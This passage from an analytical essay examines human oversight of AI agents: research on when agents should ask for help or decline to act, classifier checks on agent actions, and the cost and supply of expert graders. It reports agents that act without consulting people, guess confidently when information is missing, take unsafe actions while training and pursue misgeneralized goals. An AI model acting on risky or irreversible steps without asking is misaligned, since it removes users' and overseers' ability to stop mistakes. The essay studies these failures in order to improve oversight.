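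The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. A company can wait 15 minutes for an answer before deleting a server, but a car in traffic can't. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) add that having a human supervisor for every AI system may become impractical as the number of systems grows. They study an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act.

The agent can decline to act, which earns nothing and gives it no information, or act, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. It starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations. It acts only when a situation is close enough to those and its evidence has not already shown that acting there is harmful. Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average regret approaches zero if the inputs come from one fixed distribution.

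They also prove that caution is necessary but has limits. An agent that always acts in the first round, however strange the input, can have an infinite expected loss. But if every input is very unfamiliar, no agent can safely learn whether acting is worthwhile. The approach also depends on a safe way to do nothing, which a surgical robot may not have halfway through an operation.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar situation

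Local generalization needs a measure of similarity that reflects risk. The 2025 paper compares a 3 mm spot on an X-ray with a 3.1 mm spot, which probably has a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good measure would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the whole measure, but it has to compute the distance to its nearest stored case exactly. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

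A video game experiment shows how the detector can fail. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent tended to run past it. The researchers let the agent ask an expert agent for help when it was unsure which move to make.

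Help improved the results, but the agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after already missing the coin. Asking at random times worked significantly better than asking when the agent was unsure. A separate detector of unusual inputs did, at best, about as well as random timing.

The agent's internal representation of the game apparently did not include the coin, which the agent had never needed in training because moving right was always enough. A rule trained on the test levels with the full image triggered requests for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. A similar rule that used only the agent's internal representation triggered more requests when the coin was absent. Any similarity measure based on that representation would therefore rate a level with a misplaced coin as familiar.

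The problem extends beyond one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways to decide when an agent should hand control to an expert, across 19 simulated environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible rule.

### Learning to ask in the Oversight Game

An agent can also learn from experience when to ask for help. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model each step as one where the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, while the overseer simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or check. The overseer can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the overseer checks. Both receive the same reward, which includes a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and checking.

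The main experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant handles email, payments and similar tools. Some steps are risky because the request is incomplete. One user, for example, asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but doesn't say how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. After training on 114 scenarios, the results on risky and safe steps, averaged over ten runs, were:

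| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| Overseer checks | 99.8% | 2.7% |

The overseer was another language model, so the experiment doesn't show how a tired or busy person would behave. The overseer also couldn't override the agent unless the agent asked, because Overman and Bayati wanted to study whether an agent would choose to ask. If a service had a million risky steps a day, an agent that asked at 99.4% of them would take the other 6,000 unchecked.

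The 3.9% also matters because most steps are safe. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of about a million sampled agent actions were irreversible, as classified by an AI model. If 0.8% of steps were risky, the agent would ask about all eight risky steps in every 1,000, but also about 39 of the 992 safe ones, so more than four out of five questions would be unnecessary. People may then start to approve them without reading.

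The agents also learned by making mistakes. In a smaller experiment, Overman and Bayati placed lava along routes that a simulated agent had already learned. The overseer could only pick a random move that avoided immediate danger. Early in training, about 15% of actions were unsafe. By the end, the agent and overseer avoided all the lava and used oversight on about 28% of steps. The unsafe actions were harmless in a simulation, but outside one they are what Plaut and colleagues want to avoid, so the method depends on a simulator that already contains the dangers.

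### Whether current agents ask

The evidence suggests that commercial models without special training often fail to ask for help. For *HiL-Bench*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured essential information in 300 programming and database tasks, then gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person questions. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four models they tested, solved 90.7% of the database tasks and 69.1% of the programming tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had complete information. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39.3% and 9.4%.

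The missing information often became apparent only after work had begun, and the models tended to guess confidently. Training a smaller model with reinforcement learning improved its questions and its success rate, and the gains carried over between the two kinds of task.

Models are more cautious when an action cannot be undone. For *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) wrote pairs of scenarios meant to differ in one feature, such as whether a file is moved to the trash or deleted permanently. Models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. There were only 12 such pairs, and some differed in more than one feature.

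But a model's judgment about a proposed action was a poor guide to its behavior. All ten models consulted the user less often when they carried out tasks with tools than when they judged written descriptions of the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so 4.2% of the time when acting, down from 47.5% when judging. The two tests differed in several ways, so Pochampally can't say which difference caused the drop.

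The three models tested did much better with explicit rules, making the right choice at least 97% of the time when a written policy stated which actions needed approval. A developer who can list the irreversible actions in advance should probably write such a policy, or have ordinary software block those actions until someone approves them. Plaut and colleagues' distance check is meant to catch the cases that nobody thought to list.

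Some products already put a second check between the agent and the action. Cursor uses a classifier to review actions not covered by its lists of permitted commands or its sandbox, a sealed-off environment. The classifier blocks about 4% of these actions and explains why, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. About 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. The check is therefore not very disruptive, but these figures do not measure how many harmful actions it misses.

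Users tend to require fewer approvals as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, so they were still paying attention. But an interruption prevents an irreversible mistake only if it comes before the agent acts.

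A developer can also reduce the need for questions by making more actions reversible. In one of Pochampally's scenarios, the user can restore a file from the trash for 30 days. If an agent moves files to the trash instead of deleting them, someone has that long to notice a mistake, and the agent can keep working in the meantime.

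## Whether expert graders can keep up with use

AI companies hire many of their expert graders through firms that recruit professionals and pay them by the hour. One is Mercor, a San Francisco startup whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Foody, puts its network at more than five million experts. The post also announced a funding round that valued the company at $20 billion.

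Only about 30,000 people work through Mercor each week, according to a company figure in *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 data workers. That is 0.6% of Mercor's network. Some workers described rushing to claim tasks before they ran out, so in common fields the limit is probably how much work clients buy.

### What graders do

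Some of this work is the kind of careful labeling an oversight budget pays for. On one Mercor project, people rated what seemed to be real users' conversations with a chatbot for how well it followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* reports that journalists who take such jobs judge whether text is clear and accurate.

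Much of the rest produces training material unconnected to deployed episodes. Professionals invent requests that make a model fail, write ideal answers, or spend days creating the emails and forecasts of a fictional company for an agent to work with. They also write rubrics, checklists of what a good answer must contain. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) gives an example from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice. When a user asks about an unresponsive neighbor, the model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria.

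A rubric often takes ten hours or more to write. At an assumed $100 an hour, ten hours costs $1,000, and a 15-minute judgment of one answer costs $25. If an AI model can apply the rubric at almost no cost, the rubric becomes cheaper after 40 answers. A developer that tests every new version on the same questions can reach 40 quickly, but a rubric for one user's conversation may never be useful again.

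### What they earn

Advertised pay varies enormously. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares ads posted on different platforms between November 7 and December 4, 2026. For law, medicine and finance work open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $24 an hour at Volga Partners and $300 at Surge AI. The site also compares narrower fields:

| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median |
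|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

These are medians, so individual ads can fall outside the range. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120. The platforms probably want different qualifications and hire in different countries, so the gaps between them do not show that one pays ten times as much as another for the same work.

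Pay can fall after people join. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said pay fell and demands rose as projects continued. About 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour when Mercor ended the project early. It then invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour.

The developer pays more than the expert receives. Mercor's contractors keep 60% to 70% of what the company bills, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*. An hour that earns the expert $100 therefore costs the developer about $143 to $167.

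### Unstable work and careful labels

Projects start and stop with little warning. One writer in Dzieza's account began a job that Mercor paused after two days and canceled a few days later. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter whose story Longreads excerpts, was hired for and fired from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told Fowler that it gives workers as much notice as it can when projects change.

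This matters for oversight because careful labeling takes time. One retail expert had to invent requests that a model would fail, and the target time for each request was cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. The expert turned off the time-tracking software and asked chatbots for help, although data companies strictly forbid this. If a grader does the same, the developer pays expert rates for an AI's opinion, and that AI may share the mistakes of the model under review.

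Other workers stopped the timer when they went over the target time and finished the work unpaid. The recorded times therefore understate how long careful work takes, and a manager who uses them to set the next target will set it too low. Companies say the tracking software lets them count hours accurately and catch people who use AI. An oversight budget could avoid some of the pressure by paying for the time hard cases take and checking a random sample of finished labels.

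The instability also wastes training. Reviewers have to learn a developer's standards, and the expert reviewers at Meta described earlier took a couple of months to do so. If a developer replaces its graders every few weeks, many of them will still be learning.

### What laboratories spend

No good statistics exist on how much AI laboratories spend on human data. *Feeding the machine* reports rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of more than $10 billion in 2025, with about five companies spending most of it. That total covers rubrics and simulated workplaces as well as judgments, so the share spent on checking deployed systems is unknown and could be small.

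Mercor's figures are firmer. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that revenue, or $559 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

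Payments to experts have grown quickly too. Mercor was paying more than $1.5 million a day in November 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). At that pace, payments would grow about 3.7-fold in a year. Mercor probably took some of this business from rivals, since several laboratories left Scale AI after Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. The whole market may therefore have grown more slowly.

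The supply of graders also depends on how hard it is to find other work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, along with people who do the work alongside a full-time job. If hiring elsewhere recovered, the platforms might have to pay graders more to keep them.

### One label for every 333 users

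OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Suppose that all 30,000 of Mercor's active experts labeled ChatGPT episodes for 30 hours a week. They would work 900,000 hours and, at $100 an hour, earn $90 million. The number of labels depends on how long each one takes:

| Time per label | Labels per week | Users per label | Expert's pay per label |
|---|---|---|---|
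| 15 minutes | 3.6 million | 333 | $25 |
| 1 hour | 900,000 | 1,333 | $100 |
| 4 hours | 225,000 | 5,333 | $400 |

Each label covers one episode, and most users have more than one. If the average user had ten conversations a week (an invented figure), there would be 12 billion episodes, and the 3.6 million labels in the first row would cover 0.03% of them.

Thirty hours a week is also optimistic. Mercor pays its contractors $4 million a day, or about $930 each per week, which covers only about nine hours of work at $100 an hour. At nine hours a week, the same 30,000 people would produce about 1.1 million 15-minute labels a week, or one for every 1,070 users. But Mercor is only one supplier. Surge AI reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024, and Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees.

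The experts also write rubrics. Laboratories order tens or even hundreds of thousands of them for a single training run, according to people in the data industry. At ten hours each, 90,000 rubrics would occupy the whole workforce in the example for a week.

Cost limits expert labelling less than it first appears. Mercor's fee would raise the weekly cost from $90 million to between $129 million and $150 million, or $6.7 billion to $7.8 billion a year. That is most of what the laboratories are estimated to have spent on data in 2025. Computing costs much more. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The expert labels would cost $1.7 billion to $2 billion over the same period.

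### Why each check takes longer

A support conversation may take 15 minutes to judge, but models now attempt much longer work. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In November 2026 it reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year.

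Checking a piece of work usually takes less time than doing it. The tasks in OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) come from 44 occupations, such as nursing and law, and take professionals about seven hours on average. Experts compared finished work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, or at least a seventh of the time needed to do the task.

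At the same ratio, 27 hours of work would take about four hours to check, as in the last row of the table. If checking time kept growing in proportion to time horizons, the developer would need ten times as many expert hours each year for the same number of labels.

That is probably too pessimistic for most products. The time horizon describes the hardest work a model can often complete, while many users will keep asking short questions. METR's tasks also have checkable answers, and software can do part of the checking when code has tests. An expert can sometimes reject bad work after finding one serious error, but approving good work takes longer because the expert has to rule out errors everywhere.

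### How far experts agree

Giving experts more time does not always produce a clear verdict. In the GDPval comparisons, two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Experts can have many reasons to prefer one version of a long piece of professional work to another. For example, one may value a thorough report that another finds too long.

If a developer wants a reliable verdict on every episode, several experts may have to judge each one. With three experts per episode, the 3.6 million labels in the example would cover only 1.2 million episodes. For estimating an average failure rate, one judgment per episode is still the better use of a fixed budget.

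HealthBench reduces the disagreement by breaking the question into smaller ones. It has 5,000 conversations and nearly 50,000 criteria, which 262 physicians helped write. OpenAI compared the AI grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians on whether replies met the same criteria. In five of seven subject areas, the grader matched physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did.

Physicians can write the criteria for a good reply and leave much of the grading to software. This works best when the important points are known in advance. If a reply contains a dangerous suggestion that no criterion mentions, the software may give it full marks. Physicians still need to read whole replies to find such gaps.

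### If a fixed share needs labels

Experts fall far behind if developers have to label a constant share of episodes. One percent of 12 billion weekly episodes is 120 million. Labeling them at 15 minutes each would take a million people working 30 hours a week and cost $3 billion a week, before any recruiting fees. At an hour each, it would take four million people and cost $12 billion a week.

Mercor's network is large enough on paper to supply the million graders, but paying them would be harder. It would cost $156 billion a year, about four times Anthropic's recent annual rate of spending on compute. That cost would double if use doubled, and double again if the average check also took twice as long.

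A developer might need to label a constant share of episodes because the law requires it, because it promises customers a human review of certain decisions, or because it wants total mistakes to stay nearly flat as use grows. If the share is small and confined to high-risk episodes, experts may still cover it. For example, if only one episode in 100,000 involved a medical emergency, reviewing all of them would require 120,000 labels a week, which would take 1,000 physicians at 15 minutes per label. This assumes software can recognize the emergencies.

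### If a fixed number is enough

If the developer instead cares about average performance, the number of labels needed can stay the same as use grows. The earlier platform needed 92,000 labels to choose a nearly optimal filter from 100 candidates, and it would need the same number with a million users or a billion. At 15 minutes per label, 767 experts could produce them in a week for $2.3 million. This work would take 2.6% of the hours in the Mercor example.

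Longer tasks weaken this advantage. At four hours per label, the same 92,000 labels would take 41% of the available hours and cost $36.8 million. Choosing episodes well or using AI raters can reduce the number of labels needed, but how much depends on the task.

The number of labels needed also multiplies when different kinds of work need different experts. If each of GDPval's 44 occupations needed its own 92,000 labels every week, labeling would take just over a million hours a week at 15 minutes per label, more than the 900,000 available. Labeling each occupation once a month would fit easily. If each label took an hour, even monthly labeling would need slightly more hours than are available.

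Measuring performance is much easier. Labeling a random sample of 1,000 episodes from each of the 44 occupations would take 11,000 hours at 15 minutes per label, or 176,000 hours at four hours per label. Either total is less than one week of the workforce's time. Foody notes that the United States has more than 800 occupations. Labeling 1,000 episodes from each of 800 occupations would take 200,000 hours at 15 minutes per label. At four hours per label, it would take 3.2 million hours, which is about three and a half weeks of the workforce's time.

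These calculations suggest that experts can keep up with measurement for the foreseeable future, and with some teaching, as long as new models learn from a limited number of labels. Laboratories' current spending is less encouraging. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist quoted in *Feeding the machine*, points out that the need for human data should fall as models become more general, yet laboratories are spending more on it than ever. This could mean that each field still needs its own labels, or that expert data has become more valuable, so laboratories buy more than they strictly need. Foody predicts that demand will keep growing, but Mercor profits if customers believe this.

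### Fields with too few experts

A field can have almost no expert graders available even when there are plenty overall. An unemployed screenwriter can't check a surgical plan, and most physicians can't check one outside their specialty. No public count shows how many qualified people in each field are willing to grade, so any list of shortages is partly guesswork.

Narrow research fields are the clearest candidates for a shortage of expert graders. Suppose 500 people in the world can judge new work in some area of condensed matter physics, and each can spare five hours a week. At four hours per label, they would produce 625 labels a week. A sample of 1,000 would take less than two weeks, but 92,000 labels would take almost three years. By then the model and the questions would have changed. Higher pay might persuade these people to grade more, but it can't produce many new physicists quickly.

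Specialized medicine probably has the same problem, since grading takes specialists' time away from patients. The shortage may be worse where the work also needs local knowledge, such as tax law in a small country whose language few outsiders read. The outlook is better for software, even though data companies say it is the largest source of demand, because many engineers can do the work and automated tests can check part of it.

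High pay is only a rough sign that expert graders are scarce. A civil rights attorney may ask for $400 an hour because clients would pay that much, even if thousands of other attorneys could do the grading. Public benchmarks don't measure scarcity, but they show where developers have less existing material to use. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more test questions in the benchmarks it compiled. By that standard, the benchmarks cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but 15 of 60 in science and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners.

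Decisions that cannot be undone need more experts than the number of labels suggests, because an expert has to be available to answer before the agent acts. Keeping one specialist on duty around the clock takes about six people working 30 hours a week, even if they get only one question a day. A field with a few dozen specialists could cover very few such systems.

The shortage may be hardest to fix in AI safety. The median ad for red-teaming and safety work, which includes trying to make models misbehave, offers US residents $90 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs. A large laboratory can easily afford that, but it is unclear whether people can reliably do the most important part of the job. In Shi and colleagues' tests, ordinary raters correctly judged whether a chatbot's message was deceptive only about 47% of the time. Specialists might do better, but a developer would have to test this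 before paying for thousands of their labels.
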